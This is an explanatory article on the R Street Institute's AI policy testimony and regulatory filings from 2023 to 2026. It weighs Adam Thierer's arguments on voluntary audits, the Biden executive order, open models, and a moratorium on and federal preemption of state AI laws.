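# R Street Institute's congressional testimony and regulatory comments on artificial intelligence

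## R Street, its witnesses and the filings they make

The R Street Institute is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that advocates free markets and limited government. Since March 2023, its staff have sent written advice on artificial intelligence to the White House, federal agencies and congressional committees, and have testified before several of those committees. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow, wrote most of the written advice. He argues that developers should be free to launch AI products without first getting the government's permission, and that agencies and courts should deal with harm under existing law when it happens.

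Officials don't have to act on the testimony or comments. The filings are useful mainly as a dated public record of what one side of the American debate on AI regulation asked for and what evidence it gave.

### Founding and funding

Former employees of the Heartland Institute, another free-market group, founded R Street on June 1, 2012. They had run Heartland's insurance and finance center and left after Heartland put up a billboard likening people who believe in global warming to Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber. R Street now has more than 70 staff and five regional offices, according to its *About R Street*. Its revenue in 2024 was $15.1 million.

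R Street is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, so donors can deduct their gifts on their federal income taxes, and the law does not require it to publish their names. It says it accepts no government funding, to stay independent. In 2020, however, it took a federally backed loan of $1 million to $2 million under the Paycheck Protection Program, the pandemic program for small employers.

Most public information about R Street's corporate donors comes from the donors themselves. Google's yearly *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* lists the politically engaged groups that receive the "most substantial contributions" from its US public policy team. The 2025 list includes R Street but gives no amounts. Amazon's *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* lists R Street among the organizations that its public policy office paid $10,000 or more that year, without giving the exact sum.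 Amazon wrote that it may disagree with some positions of the groups it supports, but believes the money will "help advance policy objectives aligned with our interests". R Street is not among the groups that Meta lists as partners in 2025, but Meta calls its list representative, so the absence proves little. One private foundation does publish an amount. The Hewlett Foundation's *R Street Institute* (2024) lists a two-year general grant of $1.25 million, awarded in March 2024. Hewlett has also funded R Street's cybersecurity program.

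Critics have used the Google connection against R Street. In June 2021 the American Principles Project (2021), a conservative group, wrote to Republicans in Congress that "Big Tech and its allies" were trying to influence policy on the right, and cited a news report that named R Street among Google's recipients. That month R Street and 12 other groups asked the House Judiciary Committee to reject two antitrust bills targeting the largest technology companies. Gizmodo's *Here's Who Funds the Tech Think Tanks* then examined each signatory's ties to those companies, and cited Google's list for R Street.

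The lists do not show whether the money affects what R Street argues. Google's list also includes the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Knowledge and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which have often pressed for tighter rules on technology companies. Thierer was making the same case years before he came to R Street, although his employer at the time, the Mercatus Center, is also on the Google, Amazon and Meta lists. The complaint about disclosure is stronger. In *Comments of the R Street Institute*, his 2023 filing on AI accountability, Thierer introduced R Street as a "nonprofit, nonpartisan public policy research organization" and did not mention corporate donors.

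### Who writes the filings

Adam Thierer has covered technology policy since 1991. According to his staff profile, he joined the R Street Institute in 2022 after 12 years as a senior fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University in Virginia. Before that he was president of the Progress and Freedom Foundation and worked for the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute. Much of the vocabulary in the filings comes from his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2016).

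When the first filing was submitted, Thierer was also a member of the Commission on Artificial Intelligence Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation, run by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. The commission issued its report on March 9, 2023, and Thierer mentioned his membership and cited the report in later filings.

A second R Street team, Cybersecurity and Emerging Threats, files separately on security questions. Its staff in 2024 included policy director Brandon Pugh and fellows Amy Chang and Haiman Wong.

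### How comments and testimony work

An agency that wants outside views publishes a request for comment or a request for information (RFI), usually in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice contains the agency's questions or a draft policy, along with a deadline, and anyone may reply. In 2026, for example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy, gave the public until July 31 to respond, and said it would post the comments on Regulations.gov. Purnell and Thierer submitted *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) on July 30.

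When an agency writes a binding regulation, a court can strike the rule down if the agency failed to answer significant objections, so comments carry some legal weight. R Street's AI comments have mostly responded to notices about policy or guidance, where the agency has no such duty and may ignore what it receives. Those comments have an effect only if they persuade someone at the agency or support someone there who already leaned that way.

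A congressional committee picks a subject and invites a handful of people to testify, and the majority party usually chooses more of them than the minority. Each witness submits a written statement in advance, summarizes it aloud in about five minutes and takes questions. Members can send further questions in writing afterwards.

The party pattern appears in a June 2024 hearing of the Joint Economic Committee, which draws its members from both chambers. Thierer (2024) testified there on AI and economic growth with three other witnesses. The contents pages of U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential* list follow-up questions from David Schweikert, a Republican, to Thierer and the physician Brian Miller, and from Mark Kelly, a Democrat, to the other two witnesses, an engineering dean and a director at Sandia National Laboratory. An invitation to testify is good evidence that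 some members wanted an argument on the record, but only weak evidence that the committee agreed with it. Republicans held the House majority every time Thierer testified on AI at a House hearing from 2024 to 2026.

House Rule XI, clause 2(g)(5) also requires witnesses to sign a disclosure form. They state on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2026) whether they represent themselves or an organization. Witnesses from outside government also declare whether they are a fiduciary, such as a director or officer, of any body with an interest in the subject. The rule covers related federal grants and payments from foreign governments but not private donations, so a think tank's witness can complete the form correctly without naming Google or Amazon.

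People who are not invited to testify can send a statement for the record, which the committee may print with the hearing. R Street's series of AI filings began with such a statement. On March 8, 2023, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, then under Democratic control, held a hearing on the risks and opportunities of AI. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists three witnesses: Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, and Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research organization.

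Thierer (2023) addressed *Statement for the Record on "Artificial Intelligence"* to Gary Peters, chairman of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, and Rand Paul, its senior Republican. The committee printed the statement in the appendix to the hearing, after one from the research institute Data & Society, and listed it under the name "R Street Initiative". Later that year, Thierer cited the statement to support the claim that the United States must lead in AI to protect its economic standing and security. He has made that argument repeatedly since.

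### Freedom to innovate and the 1990s model

Thierer starts from a default he calls the freedom to innovate, or permissionless innovation, under which developers may launch products without prior approval. The alternative is precautionary regulation, which restricts a technology until its makers show that it is safe. Thierer usually says this approach treats new AI as "guilty until proven innocent". The two sides disagree about who should carry the burden of proof before anyone knows how much harm a product will do.

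The choice of default largely settles the timing of rules. A developer must satisfy ex ante rules before releasing a product, while ex post rules punish or remedy harm after it occurs. For an AI tool that screens job applicants, an ex ante law might require the developer to submit a bias test before selling it. Under an ex post system, the developer sells the tool, and an applicant or a federal agency can sue under civil rights law if it discriminates. Ex ante rules can keep useful products off the market, and the people who would have benefited may never know it. Ex post rules let the first victims come to harm and depend on them to detect the problem and prove it.

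R Street accepts ex post rules. Thierer (2024), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "White House Overreach on AI"*, told a House subcommittee that agencies were already using product recalls, the law on unfair and deceptive practices, and civil rights law against faulty algorithms. He favored a sectoral approach, in which existing agencies handle AI in the fields they already regulate and Congress creates no general AI regulator. He counted 436 federal departments and 2.2 million civilian workers, and wanted Congress to see whether they could handle AI before adding to them.

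His model is the internet policy of the 1990s. In its July 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, the Clinton administration advised that the private sector should lead, that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online commerce, and that any necessary law should be minimal, predictable and simple. Congress had passed the Telecommunications Act the year before, including Section 230, which shields websites from most liability for what their users post.

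Thierer told the subcommittee that this "winning bipartisan vision" had allowed digital technologies to be "born free", while Europe chose heavy regulation and fell behind. His evidence was that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American and that it was "difficult to name any from Europe". The gap is real, although Europe does have at least one large software company, Germany's SAP. It is much harder to say how much of the gap comes from regulation, because American companies also had a huge home market in one language, plentiful venture capital and a decades-old lead in computing.

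Two years later, Thierer (2026) compared industries within the United States in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "The Telecommunications Act of 1996"*. He said the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had kept regulating telephone companies and broadcasters in detail after 1996, while computing, e-commerce, smartphones and video streaming grew quickly because they escaped its "Mother, May I" licensing. This is a better test than the comparison with Europe, but still a loose one, since telephone networks and broadcasters also face high fixed costs and limited radio spectrum. The testimony also complicates the history, because Thierer had worked with members of Congress on what became the 1996 act and now judged that it had not lived up to expectations. R Street wants Washington to repeat the part of the 1990s when it left a new industry mostly alone.

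The usual objection is that Washington also left the industry's harms alone, and that a policy of acting only after harm occurred meant it seldom acted. When the AI filings began in 2023, Congress still had not passed a general consumer privacy law, and companies had built large businesses on personal data. A few of them had come to dominate search, social media and online retail. Section 230 had also narrowed the after-the-fact remedies R Street relies on, because people with complaints about a post often could not sue the platform that carried it.

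Thierer replied to concerns about the power of large technology companies by saying that it is better to have them in the United States than in China or Europe. That argument is about national advantage and doesn't help a customer with a grievance against one of them. He has a better answer on remedies, arguing that existing law already applies to AI and that Congress can fill a real gap with a narrow statute. In 2024 he said that data privacy and driverless cars had enough support in both parties for separate bills, and warned that one bill covering everything would fail. But Congress had known about the gap in privacy law since the 1990s and had not filled it. Thierer also expects competition to check careless developers, and argues that heavy compliance costs would weaken that competition by burdening small firms most.

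From 2024, R Street used the same reasoning to ask for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, and for a "learning period moratorium", a temporary legal bar on new AI-specific regulation. Thierer's busiest period before Congress was in 2025, when, according to R Street, he testified at three House hearings between April 8 and June 5. The table lists the main filings from March 2023 onward.

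| Date | Recipient | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| March 8, 2023 | Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Risks and opportunities of AI |
| 2023 | National Telecommunications and Information Administration | AI accountability |
| March 21, 2024 | House Oversight Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation | The Biden executive order on AI |
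| June 4, 2024 | Joint Economic Committee | AI and economic growth |
| April 8, 2025 | House Science Subcommittee on Research and Technology | The Chinese developer DeepSeek and competition with China |
| May 21, 2025 | House Energy and Commerce Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade | European and state regulation of AI |
| June 5, 2025 | House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform | The federal government's own use of AI |
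| 2025 | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Existing federal rules that hold back AI |
| March 26, 2026 | House Energy and Commerce Subcommittee on Communications and Technology | The Telecommunications Act of 1996 |
| July 30, 2026 | Federal Trade Commission | Proposed policy statement on AI accuracy |

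## 2023 and 2024: against mandatory audits and the Biden executive order

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, asked the public how AI developers could show that their systems are trustworthy. NTIA advises the president on telecommunications and information policy and cannot regulate AI companies. In its notice in the Federal Register (2023), NTIA set a June 12 deadline for comments and promised only a report.

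Many of the 34 questions in the notice concerned AI audits and algorithmic impact assessments. An AI audit is a check of an AI system against stated criteria, by its developer or an outsider. An algorithmic impact assessment is a written analysis of the effects a system may have on people, which developers usually prepare before anyone uses it. For example, a bank could audit a lending model by comparing its approval rates for different racial groups. Before using the model, the bank could write an impact assessment identifying which borrowers the model might hurt.

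NTIA received more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 of them from private individuals, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024). Companies and trade associations wrote nearly half of the roughly 175 comments from organizations.

### The case for voluntary audits

Thierer told NTIA to encourage audits and impact assessments but not to require them. He thought they could build trust and help hold companies to their public promises, and noted that many organizations were already working on voluntary versions. He wanted the government to stay "design-agnostic" and let developers and other interested groups work out what suits each use.

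His main objection to a mandate was about measurement. "Auditing an algorithm is nothing like auditing an accounting ledger," he wrote, because a ledger's numbers either add up or they don't. Most of the values NTIA asked about are hard to measure, and people disagree about what they mean. For example, a hiring tool can pick men and women at the same rate overall but pick equally qualified men and women at different rates, so whether it passes an audit could depend on which rates the auditor compares.

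Thierer supported this point with a 2022 paper by Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, who argued for audits but admitted that the "basic components and commitments of this still nascent field" needed more work. Goodman, a law professor, later became the principal author of NTIA's report on the comments, which favored mandatory audits of some systems.

The contrast with accounting is weaker than it looks, because financial auditors also make judgments, such as how much of the money owed to a company it will ever collect. They can do so fairly consistently because a standards body has written rules and a regulator inspects the auditors. Goodman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, treated that system as a possible model for AI. Congress built the financial audit system in response to crises, starting with the securities laws of the 1930s and adding an oversight board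 for auditors in 2002, after Enron collapsed. Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, also compared AI audits to financial ones, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). So did the accounting firm PwC, which sells audits and therefore had an interest in the matter, and which called financial reporting the "gold standard" for AI policy to copy.

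Thierer was right that AI had no comparable rulebook in 2023, but how much this matters depends on the audit. If a company claims that its software finds 95% of tumors on a scan, an auditor can test the claim and get close to a yes-or-no answer. Goodman wanted audits to do at least this much. An audit of whether a system is "trustworthy" in general is closer to what Thierer feared, because the auditor has to choose the criteria. Audits for discrimination in hiring or housing fall in between, because existing law supplies much of the definition but auditors still have to decide how to test for it and on what data.

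Thierer also wanted regulators to judge how an AI system performs in a particular setting, not how it is designed. He expected rules about the development process to bring delay and paperwork. For the same reason, he opposed any requirement that AI be fully explainable. A large neural network reaches its answer through an enormous number of arithmetic steps, and he quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's remark that listing them all is "not an explanation that a human can understand". He added that forced disclosure could expose trade secrets and private data, or weaken a system's security.

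NTIA ultimately asked developers to document their training data, test results and known limits, and to make systems clear enough for people to question the output, which is less than full explainability. Thierer's preferred remedies depend on these records. If a rejected applicant sues over a biased hiring tool, someone has to find out what the tool did. Goodman noted that several federal regulators had complained that "black box" systems made it hard to tell whether a company was obeying the law. Remedies after the fact will often fail unless a rule has already required the company to keep records.

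Thierer again favored the sectoral approach. He named agencies already working on AI, such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and expected courts to deal with new problems as cases came up. He asked NTIA to build on the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had issued in January 2023. He said NTIA could bring developers and other groups together to agree on best practices, as it had done on earlier internet questions.

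Thierer also argued that NTIA had opened its inquiry "without statutory authorization" and that any agency that wanted to mandate audits would need clear direction from Congress. The first objection is weak, because collecting opinions is ordinary work for a presidential adviser. The second is stronger, and NTIA later accepted part of it, writing that some agencies already had the power to require evaluations and others might need new authority. Thierer's free-speech objection was that algorithms are to some degree speech, so officials with the power to order audits of an online platform could use it to interfere politically with what the platform carries.

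### The EU cost figure

The only cost estimate in Thierer's comments concerned the EU's AI Act, a general AI law that European institutions were still negotiating. He wrote that "the European Commission itself estimates" the Act's mandates would cost roughly $193,000 to $330,000 upfront, plus $71,400 a year in maintenance. He used these figures to argue that similar rules would burden small firms and open-source developers in the United States.

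Thierer's footnote cites a 2021 study that outside researchers wrote for the Commission. The European Commission (2021) stated in the study's opening pages that the study reflects only its authors' views and that the Commission does not guarantee the data. The amounts are in euros. At the June 2023 exchange rate of about $1.08 to the euro, the range would be $208,000 to $356,000, with $77,000 a year after that. The currency difference made the Act look slightly cheaper in Thierer's account than in the study.

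His mistake about what the money covers is more serious. The study, as quoted by Tech Monitor, gives the range as the cost of setting up a quality management system and completing a conformity assessment for one AI product. A quality management system is a company's set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products, and a conformity assessment checks that a product meets the Act's requirements. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that worked on the study, explained that the estimate was for an "entirely new" quality management system. A company that already had one would pay much less.

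The number was already in dispute two years before Thierer used it. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, had used the same study to warn that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS replied that this was too high and that he had overestimated how much of the economy the high-risk rules would reach. In education, for example, they would cover AI that grades students or decides who gets a place, but not other classroom software. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said they had left the cost of quality management systems out of their own impact assessment. They said including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI already had such systems, but Mueller stood by his calculation.

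Thierer was writing about small firms, and a start-up selling its first high-risk product may well have no quality management system. The range is a reasonable estimate for that company, but it leaves out requirements such as record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The study estimates that these would add about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, according to DataGuidance. The range is still a poor guide to what the Act would cost most AI developers, because many of their products would not count as high-risk.

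### What NTIA recommended

Many commenters wanted binding duties. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, told NTIA that self-regulation and self-certification would not protect workers and consumers. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, said companies would not do serious audits without legal pressure. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two allied groups, in a report that Goodman quoted, distrusted "any regulatory regime that hinges on voluntary compliance".

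Some in the industry also supported more regulation than R Street did. BSA, a trade association for software companies, supported requiring companies to carry out their own impact assessments of high-risk systems. OpenAI favored licensing for future models far more capable than those of the time. R Street was closer to the Business Roundtable and the technology lobby TechNet, which both opposed mandatory outside audits.

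NTIA responded on March 27, 2024, with its *AI Accountability Policy Report*, which makes eight recommendations. R Street could accept several of them. NTIA wanted agencies to write audit guidelines with developers and other groups, build on NIST's work, and pay for research on testing. The table shows where NTIA and R Street differed most.

| Issue | R Street, 2023 | NTIA, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
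| Audits | Voluntary | Mandatory for some high-risk systems |
| Timing | Mainly remedies after harm occurs | Evaluation before release for some systems, and again afterwards |
| Oversight | Existing agencies and courts | Existing agencies, plus federal capacity to handle risks that cross sectors |
| Records | Voluntary best practices | National registries of high-risk uses, incidents and audits |
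| Federal contractors | No proposal | A duty to adopt sound AI risk practices |

Both sides agreed that AI auditing was immature. Thierer concluded that the government should not require it yet, while Goodman expected a requirement to make the field mature faster. She conceded that auditing every high-risk system at once might not be feasible, and suggested that some requirements start later. Her best evidence came from company reporting on environmental and social performance, which became more standardized as investors demanded clarity and governments required or rewarded better reports.

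Her approach risks "audit-washing", a danger she and Trehu had themselves identified, in which weak criteria make a system look better than it is. A legal duty to audit before good standards exist would encourage it. Delaying the mandate, then starting with claims that an auditor can test, seems a better way to address that danger than requiring audits immediately or waiting indefinitely.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had told NTIA that an audit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Another group of commenters called the expense modest compared with the cost of developing an AI system. Goodman thought the government could keep audit costs down by sharing the work of writing standards and by limiting auditors to specific questions. She acknowledged the arguments against mandatory audits and cited seven commenters, not including R Street, as examples of those who made them.

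### The executive order

On October 30, 2023, while NTIA was still working on its report, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies more than 100 pages of instructions on AI. The most contested part required companies training the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. That requirement was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry to meet national defense needs.

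Thierer (2024), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, told a House subcommittee on March 21, 2024, that Biden's executive order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head" by using a law Congress passed to encourage production to restrain some kinds of AI. He cited a letter in which 20 state attorneys general made the same complaint to the Commerce Department. He also objected to the order's open-ended language on "algorithmic discrimination" and its encouragement of tougher FTC action, which he saw as steps toward a regulatory system that Congress had never approved.

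Besides its production powers, the Defense Production Act lets the government collect information from companies about industries that matter to defense, which is a closer fit for a reporting rule. Thierer's objection is stronger if it is about how far that power should extend, since most AI models are commercial products with civilian customers. He exaggerated when he claimed that the order treated new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent", because developers had to report on their models but did not need permission to release them. But he called other parts of the order "more reasonable" and praised its steps to bring in more skilled immigrants.

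R Street seems not to have taken part in one of the main consultations under the order. NIST asked for advice on the tasks the order gave it, and its published list of responses, which covers only that request, has no entry for R Street. The list includes a response from 20 states, apparently the attorneys general's letter that Thierer cited.

R Street did respond to another request under the order, about open models. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that others can download and alter the model. Biden had told the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of these models, and NTIA asked for comments. Thierer (2024) replied in *R Street Submits Regulatory Comments* on March 20, the day before he testified. He opposed arbitrary limits on what open models can do and any official preference between open and closed ones.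 He found it ironic that NTIA, after spending the previous year worrying that AI was too opaque, now worried that it might be too open.

Thierer argued that the greatest danger would be for the United States to lack powerful open models of its own. He cited as evidence Falcon 180B, which a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi released in September 2023. It was about two and a half times the size of Meta's Llama 2, which had been the largest open model for less than two months. Size is a crude measure of ability, but the release showed that American rules could not stop other countries from building large models.

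Thierer thought the law should target harmful uses and the people behind them, not the models. That is harder with open models, because a developer cannot recall the weights once other people have copied them. He mentioned the difficulty of controlling later uses but did not change his recommendation. In July 2024 NTIA advised against restricting open weights for now and asked the government to monitor the risks, which was close to what he wanted. The federal government never imposed the limits he feared, but the best open models are now Chinese, so light regulation was not enough to keep the United States ahead.

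In the same comments he welcomed the new U.S. AI Safety Institute, the NIST unit now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He thought it could develop better ways to measure risk without imposing mandates. He opposed compulsory rules but was content for the government to test AI and write voluntary standards.

### Ten principles and the House task force

On February 20, 2024, the House leaders of both parties announced a task force on AI, with the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu as its chairmen. Thierer published ten principles for it the next day and attached them to his March testimony. In short, he asked its members to:

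1. keep the freedom to innovate as the default, as in the internet policy of the 1990s;
2. rely on flexible standards that developers and other groups negotiate, such as the AI RMF;
3. take a sectoral approach and split AI policy into smaller bills;
4. regulate what AI systems do, not how developers build them;
5. define AI clearly, and avoid requiring every system to be explainable;
6. look for ways to preempt state and local rules that would fragment the national market;
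7. preserve Section 230, and ideally extend it to new AI systems;
8. give agencies more money or training to fight AI fraud where they need it;
9. welcome foreign AI companies, workers and investment;
10. weigh the importance of AI to national security and competition with China.

The seventh principle is hard to reconcile with R Street's reliance on remedies after the fact, because extending Section 230 to chatbots would block many of the lawsuits that could provide those remedies. He defended the extension as protection against a flood of litigation. The eighth principle is a useful concession that existing agencies may not be ready to police AI with their current staff and budgets.

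The task force, with 12 members from each party, published its report on December 17, 2024. Like R Street, it preferred to leave AI to the agencies that already regulate each field and to legislate in small steps. It also found little evidence for restricting open models. On state laws, it was more cautious than Thierer and recommended a study of existing federal and state rules. It gave more attention to people affected by AI and wanted humans to stay involved when AI helps make highly consequential decisions.

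The overlap doesn't show that R Street persuaded the task force, because the chairman, Obernolte, already held at least one of the views R Street was recommending. He had argued in June 2023 that AI rules should focus on outcomes, and Thierer quoted him in support of the fourth principle.

In a footnote to his testimony, Thierer warned that a different president could change the executive order "with the stroke of a pen", and urged Congress to pass something more stable. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Congress had still not passed the national framework Thierer wanted by then.

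## 2024 to 2026: from a pause on AI rules to federal preemption of state law

In the sixth of his ten principles for the House task force, Thierer asked Congress to look for ways to preempt state AI rules. His June 4, 2024 testimony to the Joint Economic Committee went further. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (Thierer, 2024) called for a learning period moratorium that would apply to both the federal government and the states. Congress would create no general AI regulator, no licensing system and no "open-ended algorithmic liability", and would preempt state and local rules that interfered with a national market. Thierer wanted exceptions for some fields that states have traditionally run, including education, insurance and law enforcement, but conceded that drawing the lines would be hard because AI affects almost every field.

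Thierer counted more than 700 federal and state AI proposals, over 100 of them in Congress. He argued that a pause would give small firms and open-source developers room to grow, and give officials time to learn which problems needed new rules. Existing law would still apply, and federal departments would review how well it covered AI. But he didn't say how long the pause should last or what evidence would justify ending it.

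He also did not define "open-ended" liability. A moratorium that blocked too many lawsuits would remove remedies R Street relies on, as would his idea of extending Section 230 to AI.

### How well the precedents fit

Thierer's best precedent is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped state and local governments from taxing internet access or imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on online commerce. Congress began with a three-year ban, renewed it several times and made it permanent in 2016. The act shows that Congress can limit how states treat a new industry without imposing a federal rule instead. But it covered only taxes, and states could still apply ordinary sales taxes to online purchases. The nearest equivalent for AI would stop states from treating a decision made by software more harshly than the same decision made by a person. Thierer wanted to block much more,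 including new safety rules.

The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 is less similar to Thierer's proposal. It limited the Federal Aviation Administration's power to set safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft, who had to give written consent after learning the risks. Companies still needed a federal license to launch, and the agency could restrict a design or practice that had killed or seriously injured someone on board, or had come close to doing so. Thierer's proposal had no such provision, and it would have covered AI systems that affect people who never agreed to the risk.

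In 2024 he correctly wrote that the space act restrained federal regulators. A year later he dropped the word "federal" and said an AI moratorium would work "in a similar fashion" by limiting state and local rules.

### The ten-year moratorium

The House Energy and Commerce Committee had asked for advice on a data privacy and security framework, and on April 3, 2025, Thierer sent it comments proposing a moratorium. In May the committee put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the Republican budget bill. Technology companies were also asking Congress to stop state rules, so the timing doesn't show that Thierer persuaded the committee.

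In *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Thierer (2025) defended the measure before one of the committee's subcommittees on May 21. With Biden's executive order gone, he now criticized the states and Europe. He warned that American developers would be caught between European rules (the "Brussels Effect") and state rules (the "Sacramento Effect").

He told the subcommittee that lawmakers had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in less than five months. His footnote cites a February 13 newsletter, which could not have counted bills introduced in the following three months. In September he told another subcommittee that more than 1,000 bills were "already pending" and cited an article he had co-written in May. Most state legislatures had finished their regular sessions by September, so many of those bills were no longer advancing.

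A count of bills is also a poor measure of regulation. An "AI-related" bill might fund a study or set rules for how a state agency buys software, neither of which would burden the entrepreneur in a dorm room whom Thierer asked the subcommittee to imagine. He did not say how many of the bills would bind private developers or how many had passed. Without those figures, the count shows that legislators were interested in AI but not what compliance would cost developers.

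His quotations from Democratic governors were better evidence, because governors do not usually ask Washington to take power away from their own states. Ned Lamont of Connecticut worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations". Jared Polis of Colorado had signed a major AI law in 2024, then asked Congress to preempt it and endorsed a federal moratorium. But 17 Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders in June to oppose the moratorium.

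Thierer denied that the moratorium would leave consumers unprotected. He added laws on product defects and judge-made common law to the existing laws he had cited in 2024. States could still pass new laws if they were technology-neutral and did not interfere with interstate "algorithmic commerce". He was right that a company can't escape a fraud or discrimination law by using AI. But he also praised the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on fake and other nonconsensual intimate images, which the House had just passed by 409 to 2. This suggests that existing law has gaps, since Congress would hardly have needed the act otherwise.

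The House passed the budget bill with the moratorium in it. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz negotiated a shorter, five-year version with more exceptions, which Thierer supported on June 30. Blackburn abandoned the deal, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Even Cruz voted for removal once the measure was lost, so the opposition was smaller than the margin suggests.

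### The narrower plan

On September 18, 2025, Thierer told a House Judiciary subcommittee that Congress could try the moratorium again or preempt particular kinds of state law. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, set out the second option in detail:

1. Congress would preempt state regulation of frontier models and the companies that build them. NIST and CAISI would oversee the models' safety and security, and Congress could give them more authority and money to do it.
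2. Congress would preempt state rules against algorithmic bias that work through AI audits or algorithmic impact assessments. Any ex ante rules on discrimination would have to be federal.
3. NIST and CAISI would run a standing working group on other conflicts between federal and state policy. It could, for example, write common definitions for child safety laws.
4. States would go on using their general laws against harmful uses of AI. They could also make policy on AI in policing, schools and elections.
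5. Congress would consider "light-touch" federal safety rules, which could include transparency requirements or tailored liability rules.

The last step was a real concession from someone who had asked Congress a year earlier to rule out new liability schemes.

The case for preemption is strongest for frontier models. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule on training also affects Texans, who cannot vote in California. Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas fellow who often writes with Thierer, told the subcommittee that training a second frontier model to satisfy one state would be a "billion dollar undertaking". Thierer added that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified information that federal officials have.

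He was vaguer about what federal oversight would involve. Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, asked how Congress should give NIST or CAISI more authority and whether one agency should set the standards. The House Judiciary Committee's transcript, *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), records his reply that CAISI had the technical ability and had survived a change of president. He didn't say whether CAISI could order a test or stop a release. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, doubted that NIST could do the work after the Trump administration's cuts, which she said had "eviscerated" it. If Congress preempted state law before giving CAISI real powers and staff, frontier developers would have no specialized regulator.

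### What would survive of Colorado's law

Colorado's AI law shows how hard the plan would be to apply. As of September 2025, state lawmakers had delayed the law's effective date to 2026. The law then covered "high-risk" systems that help make important decisions about people in fields such as jobs, housing, lending and insurance. For example, a large property company in Denver might use AI software to screen tenants and reject someone with a low score.

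| Rule in September 2025 | Likely result under Thierer's plan |
|---|---|
| The software developer must give the property company documents on the system's data, limits and risks | Preempted as regulation of development |
| The property company must complete an algorithmic impact assessment | Preempted explicitly |
| The property company must tell applicants it is using AI and explain a rejection | Unclear |
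| Both companies must take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Unclear |
| Under a separate, general law, landlords may not discriminate | Survives |

Some cases are unclear because Thierer drew the line between federal and state authority in two ways. He suggested that Washington should handle the development of AI and states should handle its use, which would let Colorado keep its rule on notices and explanations. But he also described the states' role as punishing harm under generally applicable laws. Colorado would lose the notice rule under that description, because the rule applies only to AI and companies must obey it before anyone has proved harm. Thierer would preempt the impact assessment, even though it looks like a rule on use because the company using the software has to write it.

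The rejected tenant could still sue under the general ban on housing discrimination. She would have a harder time if she never learned that software had scored her, or if nobody had checked how the software treated people like her.

### Neil Richards's case against broad preemption

Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, opposed Thierer at the September hearing. He argued that AI is a cluster of changing technologies, which would be hard to define carefully in a general preemption law. He also called it "reckless" for Congress to take away the states' power to respond to AI's harms while some of those harms are still unknown.

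He also pointed to the states' record. States passed the laws that require companies to report data breaches, publish privacy policies and limit their use of facial recognition, while Congress passed no general privacy law. If Congress had barred states from regulating the internet in 2000, he said, Americans would have had none of these protections. Thierer's history of the 1990s leaves out most of this state lawmaking, and the American technology industry grew enormously while it was happening.

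Richards overstated his case when he said that without state privacy and security laws, people would still be afraid to give Amazon their credit card numbers. Amazon was taking card payments years before California passed the first data breach notification law in 2002, and a federal law from the 1970s already limited cardholders' losses from fraud. His history shows that an industry can thrive under state rules, but not that the rules caused it to thrive.

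Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, asked whether Congress had ever overridden state laws while it was still deciding what to do. Richards could not think of a case. The Internet Tax Freedom Act comes close, since Congress blocked state taxes without imposing a federal one, but it was far narrower than a moratorium on AI rules. The Republican chairman, Darrell Issa, agreed that preemption without a federal solution "would not be well received".

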